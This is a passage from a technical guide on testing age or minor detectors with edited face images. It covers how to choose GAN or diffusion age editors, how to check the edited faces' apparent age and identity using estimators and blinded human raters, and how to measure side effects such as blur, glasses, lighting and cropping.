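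That figure of 21 to 27 years is the error of estimators trained on the generated faces, so it doesn't mean that each face looked that much too old or too young. A second experiment gives stronger evidence about the faces. When Götzinger and Frick replaced the intended ages with ages from an existing estimator and trained again, the error fell by about half. The faces looked believable, but many didn't show the intended age.

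A face may not look the age specified in the prompt or edit. A tester can generate or edit faces across a wide range of target ages, then have people sort the pictures by apparent age. The tester will need more pictures than the final test will contain, since some ages will have too many and others almost none.

### Choosing between a GAN and a diffusion editor

Neither family is clearly more accurate on age. When Liu and colleagues ran tests on cropped celebrity portraits, using Qwen-VL to judge age, the average error was 4.6 years for Cradle2Cane, 6.3 for SAM and 7.9 for FADING. On FG-NET, an older collection with many childhood photographs, SAM had the lowest error at 5.3 years, compared with 5.8 for Cradle2Cane.

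The type of photograph makes a bigger difference. When Liu and colleagues moved from cropped portraits to ordinary photographs with varied poses and backgrounds, SAM's identity score fell from 72 to 55, while Cradle2Cane's fell from 70 to 67 and FADING's from 75 to 73. A detector that has to work on web images or casual selfies needs similar test pictures, and a diffusion editor is the better choice for making them. It may still alter clothing or background, particularly in large edits.

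A GAN with a linear age direction is easier to control than a diffusion model for cropped, front-facing portraits and age changes of a few years. The tester can repeat an edit exactly, change its strength in tiny steps and inspect the photographs that determined the direction. A diffusion model is trained on a vast collection of web images, and nobody can say precisely what it associates with "17-year-old".

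Speed is less of a constraint than it used to be. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, FADING took 61 seconds per image, so a test with 5,200 images would take about 88 hours. Cradle2Cane took 0.56 seconds per image, or about 49 minutes for the same test, and SAM took 0.39 seconds per image.

A tester with enough time should edit the same portraits with both a GAN, as the main method, and a diffusion model run on the tester's own computer, as the second. The diffusion edits should all use the same noise level and the same prompt except for the age, with one seed per person. The tester can then compare the results in the same way as those of two GAN methods. Agreement between a GAN and a diffusion model is stronger evidence than agreement between two StyleGAN2 editors, but both were trained on photographs in which age correlates with glasses, hairstyles and make-up, so they can still make the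 same mistake.

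## Checking the edited face's age and identity

When a tester asks for a 17-year-old, the editing model may return a face that looks 24, or one that looks 17 but like a different person. In the second case, the original and edited images are no longer a counterfactual pair. The tester therefore has to check the age and identity of every edited face before running the detector, using judges whose own errors are known.

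### How an age estimator can confirm its own mistakes

Automatic estimators are the usual way to check an edited face's age because they can process thousands of faces in minutes. Their estimates become unreliable when the same estimator, or a closely related one, is used to train the editor, to score the edited faces and as part of the detector under test.

Suppose this estimator underestimates the age of any adult with very smooth skin by ten years, and a tester asks the editor to make a 27-year-old man look 17. The editor has learned to lower the estimate by smoothing skin, so it smooths his skin and leaves his adult jaw unchanged. The estimator and the detector both give his age as 17, so the detector outputs "minor". The tester records a correct response to age, but the man still looks 27 to anyone who sees the picture.

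An age estimator called DEX guided SAM's training. When Zhu and colleagues checked SAM's faces with MiVOLO, an estimator that wasn't used in that training, the faces with a target age of 15 had an average estimated age of 19.0. This doesn't prove that SAM had learned DEX's false cues, because MiVOLO also makes mistakes, but a tester who checked the faces only with DEX could easily miss such a gap.

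Two age estimators with different names may have learned from the same photographs, or one may have learned from ages that the other assigned. A tester should find out which images trained each model and who or what labelled them. Companies that sell detectors often don't publish this.

An experiment by Mi and colleagues helps show how much circularity matters. They trained their editor, TimeMachine, on roughly one million faces whose ages MiVOLO had estimated. MiVOLO also supplied the editor's numerical description of each age. The researchers then edited 500 portraits to seven ages from 10 to 70 and scored the results with MiVOLO and four estimators that had no part in TimeMachine's training. The table gives the average error in years.

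| Age judge | TimeMachine | SAM | FADING |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiVOLO | 3.1 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Phi-4 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 5.0 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| MIVIA | 5.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Faceptor | 8.8 | 10.9 | 10.3 |

TimeMachine's error rises under every outside judge. The errors of SAM and FADING, which don't use MiVOLO, rise too. Averaged over the four outside judges, the increase is 2.8 years for TimeMachine, 3.0 for SAM and 3.4 for FADING, so most of it probably comes from differences between the judges rather than from circularity. The ranking is fairly reliable, since TimeMachine stays ahead under all five judges, but the size of the error is uncertain and ranges from three to nine years depending on the judge.

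The judges' age estimates also differed for faces whose age had not been edited. On 10,000 of TimeMachine's training images, each of the four judges' estimates differed from MiVOLO's by about five years on average. Even the median of the four estimates was more than five years from MiVOLO's for 22% of the faces.

### Validating an estimator on real minors

An age estimator that works on adults can fail badly on children. *Facial Age Estimation* (2025), a review of the technology and the law around it, notes that a proper test needs pictures of both. In 2022, *AgeTransGAN for Facial Age Transformation with Rectified Performance Metrics*, by Hsu, Xie and colleagues, showed what can happen without such a test. Many studies of age editing had used Face++ to check their results. Hsu and colleagues assembled the Cross-Age Face dataset (CAF), 4,000 photographs of 520 people with known ages, and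 ran both Face++ and their own estimator on it.

| Age group | True mean age | Mean estimate, Face++ | Mean estimate, new estimator | Mean absolute error, new estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1.2 | 19.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 3–6 | 4.5 | 27.7 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| 7–9 | 7.9 | 29.7 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| 10–14 | 12.0 | 28.7 | 14.0 | 5.7 |
| 15–19 | 17.1 | 27.4 | 18.0 | 5.4 |
| 20–29 | 24.0 | 29.3 | 25.4 | 3.5 |

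Face++ gave children with a mean age of 4.5 nearly the same average estimated age as people in their twenties. Under this measure, even a flawless edit to that age would have had an error of more than 20 years.

Face++ may have improved since then, and Kar and colleagues still used it in 2026 to score edits to childhood ages. They also found that Face++ gave an average age of 65.1 to real faces that DEX had labelled 60. Some of the seven-year error they measured for edits to ages 15–19 may therefore come from Face++ rather than from the edits.

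The new estimator's averages are close to the truth because errors in both directions cancel out, but its individual estimates for people aged 15 to 19 were still off by 5.4 years on average. Such an estimator can show whether a large batch of edits looks too old, but not whether one particular face looks 17 or 19.

For the audit of generated faces in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), the researchers planned to use FairFace to estimate ages. Their main validation set contained no children or adolescents, so they sensibly added two collections that did. Most of FairFace's mistakes put a face in a neighbouring age group. Such mistakes matter little in a study of broad age groups, but they matter more when testing a minor detector, which has to separate two neighbouring groups.

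Estimators also tend to err towards the middle of the age range. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) reports that a model overestimated the ages of younger people and underestimated those of older people on every dataset. The change came somewhere between ages 30 and 40, so teenagers fall in the overestimated group. On photographs labelled with both apparent and chronological age, the model's error was 4.2 years for apparent age and 4.8 years for chronological age. Since an edited face has only an apparent age, the tester should validate an estimator against human age ratings of real photographs.

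If the pull is regular, the tester can correct for it. Suppose that for real faces with apparent ages from 13 to 25, the estimator's average output follows

estimate = 5 + 0.8 × apparent age

A face that looks 17 then gets 18.6, and a tester who took this at face value would reject a good edit as too old. Solving for apparent age gives

apparent age = (estimate − 5) / 0.8

which turns 18.6 back into 17. The correction also divides random errors by 0.8, so an error of 3 years becomes 3.75. And it carries over to edited faces only if the editor adds nothing that affects the estimator, which the tester can check on a few hundred edited faces that people have rated.

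Age estimates from vision-language models need the same caution. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) used two such models to score how far edits had changed a person's apparent age. It treated the scores as group-level signals rather than facts about individuals, and checked the main patterns with human annotators. A tester can similarly use an estimator to screen thousands of drafts, then have people judge every face that goes into the test.

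### Asking people how old a face looks

A face's apparent age is defined by human ratings. But raters who know that a picture shows an adult made younger may look for traces of the adult, and raters who know the target age may shift their estimates towards it, so raters should not know either fact.

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, had nine people rate each generated face on a five-point scale from "child" to "senior". The averages rose with the intended age, which confirmed that the edits worked in broad terms. Five points can't separate 17 from 19, so a test near the boundary needs ages in years. A suitable procedure is:

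1. Mix the edited faces with null edits of people aged 13 to 25 whose ages are on record. All the pictures then carry similar traces of processing, so raters can't pick out the age edits by their artefacts.
2. Show each rater only one version of each person, in random order and at a fixed size.
3. Ask for an age in whole years, then whether the person is more likely under 18 or over.
4. Leave questions about realism until the end, because they reveal that some of the faces are artificial.
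5. Repeat a few pictures later in the session to measure how consistent each rater is.

The null edits show the bias in the raters' age estimates. If raters judge real 17-year-olds to be 18.5 on average, an edited face that they also judge to be 18.5 looks like a typical 17-year-old, even though most people would call it an adult. The test report should give both facts.

Faces that look close to 18 need more raters. If individual ratings of one face have a standard deviation of σ years, the average of m ratings has a standard error of σ/√m. With σ = 4, the standard error is 1.3 years for nine raters and 0.8 years for 25. If nine raters give an average of 17, the 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 14.4 to 19.6, well past 18. A tester could collect nine ratings for every face and 16 more whenever the first average falls between 15 and 21.

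Photographs of real minors need the same restricted access here as in the rest of the test, which rules out open crowd-working sites.

### Reporting disagreement about age

Two faces can have the same average age estimate and be very different test cases. Raters might all put one face between 17 and 19 but split evenly between 15 and 21 on another, and both could average 18. For each face, the tester should publish the median, the range that contains the middle half of the ratings, and the share of raters who chose "under 18".

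The tester can also use the last figure to score a detector fairly. The tester can call a face a clear minor if at least 80% of raters chose "under 18", a clear adult if at most 20% did, and contested otherwise. Another tester may prefer 90% to 80%. An "adult" label on a clear minor is an error by the standard of apparent age. Neither label is plainly wrong on a contested face, so those results belong in a separate row of the table.

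Some disagreement is normal, because people also disagree about the ages of real 18-year-olds. It is a warning sign if people disagree more about the edited faces than about null edits with the same median age, because this suggests that the edited faces show conflicting signs of age, such as a child's jaw with an adult's skin.

Confidence intervals have to account for raters who consistently guess high or low. Mi and colleagues handled this well when 49 people compared their editor with two others. They calculated one score per participant, then randomly resampled the participants 100,000 times, with repeats allowed, to see how much the average varied. Treating all 980 comparisons as independent could have made the result look more certain than it was.

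### Measuring whether two faces show the same person

A face recognition model turns each face into a vector of numbers called an embedding. Training places pictures of one person close together and pictures of different people further apart. The usual measure of closeness between embeddings a and b is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a·b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of two face vectors equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) have a similarity of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, the software would accept the first pair as one person and reject the second.

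Every model has its own scale, so the tester has to set the threshold from data, by comparing many pairs of different people and picking the value that, say, only one pair in 1,000 exceeds. A higher threshold lets through fewer false matches but rejects more genuine ones.

Genuine photos of the same person become less similar as that person grows up. *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (Singh, 2024) found that the share of children correctly matched fell from 98.5% after two years to 71.3% after eight. In *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers* (2026), the best matcher recognised fewer than half even at the shortest interval. A correct edit from age 20 to age 5 should therefore lower the similarity score somewhat, and a nearly perfect score may mean that the face has barely changed.

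Kar and colleagues found this problem in an older GAN editor, HRFAE. People rated it highly for preserving identity, mainly because its pictures were almost identical to the originals. According to Face++, its faces for ages 15 to 19 missed the target by 21 years.

When Mi and colleagues removed the parts of TimeMachine that receive the target age, the average age error rose from 3.2 to 20.6 years, but identity similarity barely changed, from 0.679 to 0.676. When they instead removed the part that receives the person's identity, similarity fell to 0.092, while the age error rose only to 4.3 years. A tester who checked only age or only identity would have missed one of these failures.

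An identity check can also be circular if it uses the same face recognition model as the age editor. SAM was trained to score well on ArcFace's similarity measure, so a high ArcFace score is weak evidence that a SAM face kept the person's identity. Mi and colleagues scored TimeMachine with AdaFace, a different model from the one that supplies TimeMachine's description of the person. Two recognition models that the editor did not use are worth including, since Luevano and colleagues found that the range of ages at which faces still matched depended heavily on the recognition model.

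### AgeTransGAN and thresholds that depend on age

Hsu and colleagues still provide the clearest demonstration that preserving a face's identity can conflict with changing its age. They used their editor, AgeTransGAN, to change faces from the 20–29 age group to nine other age groups. They trained several versions, some with an extra term that rewarded similarity to the original face, as measured by a pretrained ArcFace model. The improved version in the table adds two other terms, which mainly train the editor to restore the original picture when it reverses an edit. The final model also learns its own representation of identity and doesn't use ArcFace.

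| Version | Matched, target 0–2 | Estimated mean age | Matched, target 15–19 | Estimated mean age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 61.5% | 1.2 | 79.5% | 20.8 |
| Basic with ArcFace | 91.7% | 7.9 | 100% | 21.5 |
| Improved | 77.4% | 1.4 | 93.7% | 17.6 |
| Improved with ArcFace | 98.3% | 8.9 | 100% | 20.2 |
| Final model | 80.3% | 1.1 | 100% | 18.7 |
| Training photographs | – | 1.5 | – | 18.9 |

For edits to ages 0 to 2, the ArcFace term raised the match rate of the basic version from 61.5% to 91.7%. But the edited faces had an estimated mean age of 7.9, compared with 1.5 for the training photographs. They matched the original adults more often partly because they looked too old for the target age range.

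The columns for ages 15–19 matter more for testing a minor detector. Adding ArcFace to the improved version raised the estimated mean age from 17.6 to 20.2, across the legal boundary. A tester who saw only the 100% match rate would have preferred these faces, and might then have counted a detector's "adult" labels as errors. The ages come from the team's own estimator, so the 2.6-year difference is more trustworthy than either average.

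Hsu and colleagues also changed the threshold for counting two faces as a match. Earlier studies applied one Face++ similarity threshold, 76.5, whatever the difference in age. Hsu and colleagues used pairs from CAF to choose a separate threshold for each age gap, such as 61.8 for comparing a face in its twenties with one aged 0 to 2. At that gap, the final model's match rate on the same pictures was 10.3% with the common threshold and 80.3% with the new one.

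Part of that jump may reflect a more lenient threshold. The common threshold allowed one false match in 100,000, while Hsu and colleagues give one in 10,000 as an example for theirs. Rates this low are also hard to measure. CAF has 341 people with a picture at 0–2 and 515 with one at 20–29, which makes about 175,000 pairs of different people if each contributes one picture per group. A rate of one in 10,000 would mean about 18 false matches among those pairs, and one in 100,000 would mean about two.

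A match rate of 80.3% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many real pairs of photos of the same person pass the same threshold at the same age gap. If 80% of them do, the editor preserves identity about as well as natural aging does, but if 99% do, the editor has failed to preserve the identity of many subjects.

The problem mostly disappears close to the age boundary. For the 15–19 group, the new threshold was 76.6, practically the same as the old one. For the 10–14 group, it was 74.2, which raised the final model's match rate from 86.7% to 95.8%. A test limited to edits between ages 15 and 25 can probably use one threshold, but a test that includes early childhood needs more than one.

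### Comparing the similarity with what growth would produce

A threshold only sets a minimum. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DiverAge*, instead estimated how similar pictures of one person should be at each combination of ages. They sorted photographs into eight age groups, averaged the similarity of same-person pairs for every two groups, and rescaled the results so that pairs within a group count as 1. Similarity generally fell as the gap widened, and it changed fastest at young ages. They then compared a sequence of edited faces with this pattern in two ways:

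deviation = average of |expected similarity − observed similarity|

drift = average of max(0, expected similarity − observed similarity)

Suppose the expected similarity is 0.6. An edit that scores 0.3 has a deviation of 0.3 and a drift of 0.3. An edit that scores 0.9 also has a deviation of 0.3, but its drift is zero. Drift suits someone searching for a missing child, where the danger is losing the likeness. Someone testing minor detectors has reason to look at deviation, since a score of 0.9 may mean the edit changed the face too little.

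Zou and colleagues compared six editors. AgeTransGAN kept the highest similarity to the source photographs but had the largest age error, 6.7 years. In their comparison of whole sequences, it also deviated most from the real pattern of similarity, by 0.155. Their own editor deviated least, by 0.056, but it had an advantage on this measure because the expected similarities had guided its edits.

The method has two problems that need fixing before it suits a boundary test. First, one of its eight age groups runs from 16 to 25, so the tester would have to recalculate the pattern with narrower groups. Second, two real photographs taken years apart also differ in pose, light and expression, while a good edit keeps all of these. A correct edit should therefore be more similar to its source than a real photograph of the person at the target age would be. High similarity is a reason to recheck the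 age ratings, but not to reject the face. For an edit from 20 to 17, the similarity should be close to that between the photograph and its null edit.

### Editing a face back to its starting age

Without a photograph of the person at the target age, a tester can edit the face to that age and back, then compare the result with the original. Yao, Farooq and colleagues (2024) did this in *Synthetic Face Ageing* with SAM, AgeTransGAN and a third GAN editor, CUSP. They edited celebrity portraits to ages from 20 upwards, then edited the results back to the twenties. In the first edit, similarity to the original fell as the target age rose, and it fell least with AgeTransGAN. In the return edit, SAM and AgeTransGAN were steadier than CUSP. Similarity between different people hardly changed, so the edited faces became less like their originals without becoming more like one another.

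An editor that does nothing passes this round-trip test perfectly. SAM and AgeTransGAN were also likely to do well because their training rewarded them for reversing their own edits. And recovering the original face is only weak evidence about the edited one. In Kar and colleagues' small celebrity test, their editor scored 0.80 for the round trip but only 0.55 when they compared the edited faces with real pictures from the target ages.

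Yao and colleagues' check of the edited ages was partly circular, because one of their two age estimators, DEX, had guided SAM and the other came from AgeTransGAN's developers. In this check, SAM was slightly more accurate than the other two editors. Both estimators gave ages that were too low for AgeTransGAN's faces when the target age was 40 or above, so the estimator from its developers did not obviously favour it. No target age was below 20, so the check did not measure accuracy for minors.

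The researchers also took real pairs of photographs and used SAM to edit the younger picture to the age of the older one. An ArcFace model recognised people less well as the age gap grew, but the decline was slightly smaller for the edited faces than for the real ones. SAM may change faces a little less than real ageing does, or ArcFace may overestimate how well the edited faces match because it was also used to guide SAM's training.

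### Asking people whether it is the same person

Liang and colleagues used human judgments as the standard for identity because the faces did not belong to real people. They varied the age, expression, pose and lighting in images of 600 invented people, then formed 12,000 image pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people. They removed the backgrounds, and nine raters judged each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different".

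The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest of the nine answers for each pair and averaged the other five. Answers ranged from 0 ("likely same") to 1 ("likely different"), and a pair counted as one person if the average was at most 0.3. Suppose the answers are 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The middle five average 0.25, so the pair passes, and the one rater who answered 1 doesn't decide the result. Cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.4 led to much the same conclusions about the recognition models the study tested.

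Raters mostly agreed with the intended identities, but they saw two different people in a significant number of pairs that the generator had made from one person. The standard deviation among the nine answers was typically about 0.3. Liang and colleagues call this good consistency, but it is more than one full step on the scale, so a tester should publish the spread along with the average.

Raters may also judge identity by the wrong features. Liang and colleagues warn that two versions of a generated face often have nearly identical hair, which could make them look like the same person even if the face has changed. *Exploring the Lands Between* (2024) found that bags under the eyes, face shape, hairstyle and make-up were among the best predictors of how similar people thought two generated faces were. A successful age edit changes some of these features, so raters may wrongly conclude that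 it changed the person's identity.

The tester can reduce both problems by hiding the hair and clothes and telling raters that the pictures may be years apart. The set should also include real pairs of one person with a similar age gap, to show how high a perfect edit could score. Pairs of different people of the same sex and similar appearance should be added to measure how often raters say "same" out of habit. Gong and colleagues had people judge age and identity separately. Using different raters for the two questions is safer still, because raters who see both versions of a face can tell that it was edited.

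### Acceptance rules fixed before the detector is run

A tester who has seen the detector's output will check a "17-year-old" labelled "adult" more closely than one labelled "minor". The tester will then tend to remove doubtful faces that the detector seemed to get wrong and keep equally doubtful ones that it seemed to get right. To prevent this, the tester should write down the rules for excluding faces in advance, and the person who applies them should not see the detector's results.

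The exact limits should come from a pilot with other faces. A reasonable set for a test near 18 would be:

- **Age:** use the median human rating as the age of the face, whatever the editor's target was. A face aimed at 17 that looks 20 becomes a test picture of a 20-year-old.
- **Size of the change:** count a pair in a test of sensitivity only if the rated ages of the edited face and the null edit differ by at least three years.
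- **Identity:** accept the pair if the trimmed average of nine human answers is at most 0.3. If either of two outside recognition models rejects it, collect nine more answers and use all 18.
- **Realism:** drop faces that most raters consider fake. Liang and colleagues' limit on fakeness removed 318 of their 12,000 same-person pairs.
- **Null edits:** apply the identity and realism rules to them as well, and drop the person at every age if the null edit fails.

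The detector under test, and any estimator related to it, should play no part in these decisions.

Even good rules for accepting faces can bias the sample, as an editor's refusals can. Suppose a tester makes 100 faces with a target age of 17 and accepts 70. The detector labels 63 of the accepted faces (90%) as minors but only 12 of the 30 rejected ones, which makes its rate 75% for all 100. If the editor turned those 30 into different people or obvious fakes, 90% is the better figure. If most of them were believable teenagers whom the recognition models and raters found hard to match, the rules removed difficult cases and 90% overstates the detector's performance. The tester should publish both rates and the counts of removed faces.

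## Checking skin, hair, lighting and framing

An edited face can look 17 and still look like the same person, but differ from its paired image in more than age. The edit may also blur the skin, remove glasses or slightly lighten the wall behind the head. The tester should measure these side effects, along with age and identity, before running the detector.

The useful comparison is between the age edit and the null edit, since both have passed through the generator. For any measurement m, such as the brightness of the background,

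side effect = m(age edit) − m(null edit)

The tester should average this difference over all the people in the test, once with its sign and once as an absolute value. If an editor makes half the backgrounds 10 levels brighter and the other half 10 levels darker, the signed average is zero but the absolute average is 10. With a diffusion editor, the tester can make two null edits of one photograph with different seeds to see how much m varies by chance.

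### Skin and hair

An edit that makes a face younger should change the skin without blurring the whole picture, but editors can do both because blurring is an easy way to remove wrinkles. To measure skin texture, a program can take a patch of cheek, subtract a blurred copy of it, and compute the standard deviation of what is left. The tester should do the same for something age doesn't affect, such as a knitted collar. If the cheek's figure falls from 6 to 3 while the collar's stays at 8, the edit changed the skin. If the collar's figure also falls, from 8 to 4, the edit softened the whole picture, and much of the "young skin" may be blur. Edits that make people older can have the opposite fault and add sharp grain everywhere.

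Make-up also smooths skin, but it is only correlated with age. Testers can look for it with a make-up classifier, but they need to check the classifier on faces of different ages. *On the effect of age perception biases for real age regression* (2019) describes suitable labels for this check in APPA-REAL, a collection of almost 8,000 photographs. The labels record four levels of make-up and four of happiness.

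Hair reflects both ageing, such as greying, and fashion, such as the cut. Segmentation software, which marks the pixels in each part of a picture, can find the hair so that the tester can compare its colour, its area and the height of the hairline before and after editing. A change in colour alone suggests greying, while a large change in area usually means a different haircut. Beards must match the specification. Recruiting clean-shaven men avoids most of the problem, though traces of stubble may remain.

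### Glasses and perceived sex

Glasses and sex are both correlated with age in the photographs that generators learn from, although neither is part of facial ageing. The best-known measurements come from the InterFaceGAN paper, *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019), which examined faces from the older generator PGGAN. For pairs of attributes, it measured the correlation between classifier scores across the faces and the cosine similarity between the attributes' directions in latent space.

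| Attributes | Correlation in generated faces | Cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|
| Age and looking male | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Age and glasses | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Looking male and glasses | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Age and smiling | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Age and pose | −0.01 | −0.06 |

A step of 10 towards "older" also moves a face 4.9 towards "male" and 3.8 towards "glasses". Shen and colleagues found almost the same correlations in the real portraits used to train the generator, PGGAN, so it had copied a pattern in its data.

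The cosine indicates the risk of a side effect but doesn't measure the effect itself. In PGGAN, making faces older barely changed their glasses score, although adding glasses made them look much older. This may be because glasses were rare in the training portraits, so an ordinary step towards "older" doesn't go far enough to add them.

A cosine near zero can also mislead. In StyleGAN, the learned age direction was almost at right angles to the glasses direction, yet it included glasses, and orthogonalisation failed to remove them. The tester therefore has to check the finished pictures for glasses, either with a classifier or by eye.

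Checking perceived sex takes more care when an edit turns an adult into a child. Boys' and girls' faces differ less before puberty, so a correct edit from adult to age 10 should make a sex classifier less certain. But the edit has failed if human viewers confidently see a girl when the source was a man.

### Expression, clothing, background and light

Smiling makes folds around the eyes that resemble wrinkles, though expression isn't part of ageing. PGGAN's age direction was only weakly related to smiling, but Shen and colleagues found that smiling was correlated with gender in StyleGAN's training photographs. An age edit that shifts perceived sex might therefore change the smile too. Testers can detect this with a smile classifier or by measuring the positions of the corners of the mouth.

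A generator redraws the whole picture, so clothes and background change too. To measure this, a program can average the absolute difference between the two images over all pixels outside the head. A small difference spread across the picture suggests compression or noise, while a large one in a small area may be a new collar or a missing earring.

Changes in light are harder to tell apart from changes in skin colour, because both affect the brightness of a cheek. If the cheek, wall and shirt all become 8 levels brighter, the light has probably changed, but if only the cheek does, the editor has lightened the skin. Comparing the left cheek with the right shows whether the light now comes from a different side. The specification normally keeps both fixed, so either change is a side effect.

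### Head shape, alignment and crop

A younger face should have different proportions, so some changes in framing are correct. Many detectors also move and scale each face before estimating its age, a step called alignment. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) describes a common version. Software finds the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, then fits these five points to a standard template. It can rotate, move and resize the face, but not stretch it in one direction.

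Suppose an adult's eyes are 60 pixels apart and the mouth is 66 pixels below them. After the face is edited to look like a child's, the eyes are still 60 pixels apart but the mouth is only 57 pixels below them. The ratio of height to width has fallen from 1.10 to 0.95. Rotating the picture, shifting it or scaling it equally in both directions doesn't change this ratio, so the aligned picture keeps this evidence of youth. Software that stretched height and width separately could remove the evidence by giving the child adult proportions.

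Alignment still alters the framing. The child's five points can't all match the template, so the software uses the best overall fit. It will probably enlarge the short face a little, which moves the eyes farther apart and may push the top of the child's relatively large forehead out of the crop. A correct change of age causes these shifts, but the detector may respond to them for reasons unrelated to age.

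How much framing matters depends on the detector. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* reports that one model's average error was 3.77 years without alignment and 2.94 years with it. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation* (2023), the choice of alignment changed the error by at most 0.19 years. That study trained a new model for each kind of alignment, while the model in the ID study relied on features learned beforehand. A finished detector can't adapt to new framing either, so the ID study's difference of 0.83 years is probably the better guide to how much framing could affect its error.

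The 2023 study also compared three crops. The tightest, which showed little beyond the eyes and mouth, gave the largest errors on all six test collections. The whole-head crop was usually best. On the CLAP2016 collection, the error was 5.06 years with the tight crop and 4.49 with the whole head. A tight crop hides most of the change in the jaw and skull, so a correct edit may have less effect on a detector that uses one.

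The tester can check head shape by measuring the distance between the eyes, the width of the jaw and the height from chin to crown. An edit that changes these too little is as faulty as one that changes them too much. *Exploring 3D-aware Lifespan Face Aging via Disentangled Shape-Texture Representations* (2023) shows examples in which the GAN editor CUSP hardly changes the shape of the face at any age, and Lifespan changes it too little for young children. Alaluf and colleagues thought Lifespan captured the change in head shape but added visible faults. Both judgments come from developers of competing editors.

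### Resolution and traces of the generator

The two images in a pair can easily differ in resolution, which is unrelated to ageing, if a tester compares a camera photograph with an editor's smaller output. Jamo (2025), in *Impact of Image Resolution on Age Estimation with DeepFace and InsightFace*, ran two free age estimators on 1,000 photographs at seven sizes. Both did best at 224 by 224 pixels, with average errors of 7.46 years for InsightFace and 10.83 for DeepFace. Errors grew substantially at low resolution and also rose at very high resolution.

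*A Call to Reflect* trained separate models at each image size. Reducing the images from 256 pixels to 64 raised the error on CLAP2016 from 4.49 to 11.34 years, but on MORPH, a more uniform collection, only from 2.81 to 3.33. The tester should save both images of a pair at the same size, in the same file format and with the same compression. To find out how sensitive a detector is to resolution, the tester can cut the same region from each null edit and save it at several sizes, which keeps the framing constant.

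Generators also introduce faults such as warped ears, repeated patterns in hair or unnaturally regular grain. The null edit contains many of these faults, but a large edit may add more. Shen and colleagues labelled 4,000 faulty PGGAN faces by hand and found a direction in latent space that separated them from good ones. A tester who edits with a GAN could fit a similar direction and check whether the age edit also moves faces towards lower quality.

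The tester can train a small classifier for any editor to tell age edits from null edits using only patches of background, and should test it on images of people who were not in its training set. If the classifier is right clearly more than half the time, the age edits have detectably changed the background, which age should not affect.

### Composition, reversibility and effectiveness

These measurements cover one feature at a time. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models*, derive three general checks from the mathematics of counterfactuals. Let f(x, a, b) be the picture that an editor produces from image x when asked to change the age from a to b. Let d be a distance between two images, such as the average difference between their pixels, and let A be an age judge. For an age edit, the checks are

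composition = d(x, f(x, a, a))

reversibility = d(x, f(f(x, a, b), b, a))

effectiveness error = |A(f(x, a, b)) − b|

Composition, reversibility and effectiveness error should all be zero. Composition measures how much a null edit changes the image. Reversibility measures how far the image is from the original after an edit to the new age and back. The effectiveness error is the difference between the requested and achieved ages.

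An editor that always returns the original image, so that f(x, a, b) = x, gets perfect scores on composition and reversibility. Both errors are d(x, x) = 0, because neither the edit nor its reversal changes anything. The editor fails only on effectiveness, where the error is |45 − 15| = 30 years if the source is a woman who looks 45 and the target age is 15.

By contrast, an editor that ignores the source and returns a stock picture of a 15-year-old has zero effectiveness error but fails composition and reversibility. Monteiro and colleagues demonstrated both cases on the task of changing one coloured handwritten digit into another.

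| Model | Composition | Reversibility | Correct digit after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the original | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.5% |
| Ignores the original | 19.04 | 19.04 | 97.1% |
| Variational autoencoder | 5.98 | 7.67 | 98.7% |
| GAN | 4.92 | 9.22 | 94.3% |

With ten digits, 10.5% is about as good as guessing. The variational autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and rebuilds it, looks good after one null edit, but after ten in a row its composition score was 17.36, nearly as bad as ignoring the original. Repeating the null edit exposes small errors that always change the picture in the same direction.

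Real editors trade off one check against another. When the researchers added and removed smiles on celebrity portraits, one setting scored 0.85 out of 1 for producing the requested expression and 3.7 for composition, where lower is better. Another setting raised the expression score to 0.93, but composition worsened to 20.9. In *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference*, Wu, McConnell and Iriondo (2024) explain that one source of the problem is training a model only to reproduce its input, which doesn't penalize it for leaving out the requested change.

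The three formulas can miss a side effect even when used together. Suppose an editor adds glasses whenever it makes a face older and removes them when it makes the face younger. The null edit changes nothing, the round trip restores the photograph and the age is right, so all three scores are perfect. Monteiro and colleagues therefore measure effectiveness for every known attribute, not only the edited one. After an age edit, the value for "glasses" should be unchanged.

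Their experiments with digits show how this entanglement arises. When colours were random in the training images, changing the digit left the hue wrong by 1.3% of its full range. When each digit had its own range of colours, the error was 10.7%. The researchers then gave random colours to 1% of the training images and resampled the images so that digit and colour were no longer correlated, which reduced the error to 2.3%. Giving extra weight to training photographs of teenagers with glasses and old people without them might similarly improve an age editor, though faces have many more attributes than digits.

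The classifiers used for measurement can also learn to rely on correlations in their training images. Those trained on the images with correlated colours recognised 90.7% of the digits, compared with 99.2% for those trained on random colours. A glasses classifier might rely partly on wrinkles, so it needs testing on young people with glasses and old people without them.

### How CounterFace checks for unwanted changes

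CounterFace, a collection of generated faces for testing face recognition, applies this idea to ordinary attributes such as beards, lipstick and hair colour. Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2026), in *Counterface*, made 144,000 candidate pairs covering 20 attributes and eight combinations of sex and ethnicity. They kept a pair only if it met three requirements:

- validity: the edited face has no unnatural distortions and shows the same person;
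- correctness: the named attribute has changed;
- specificity: the other attributes on the list have not.

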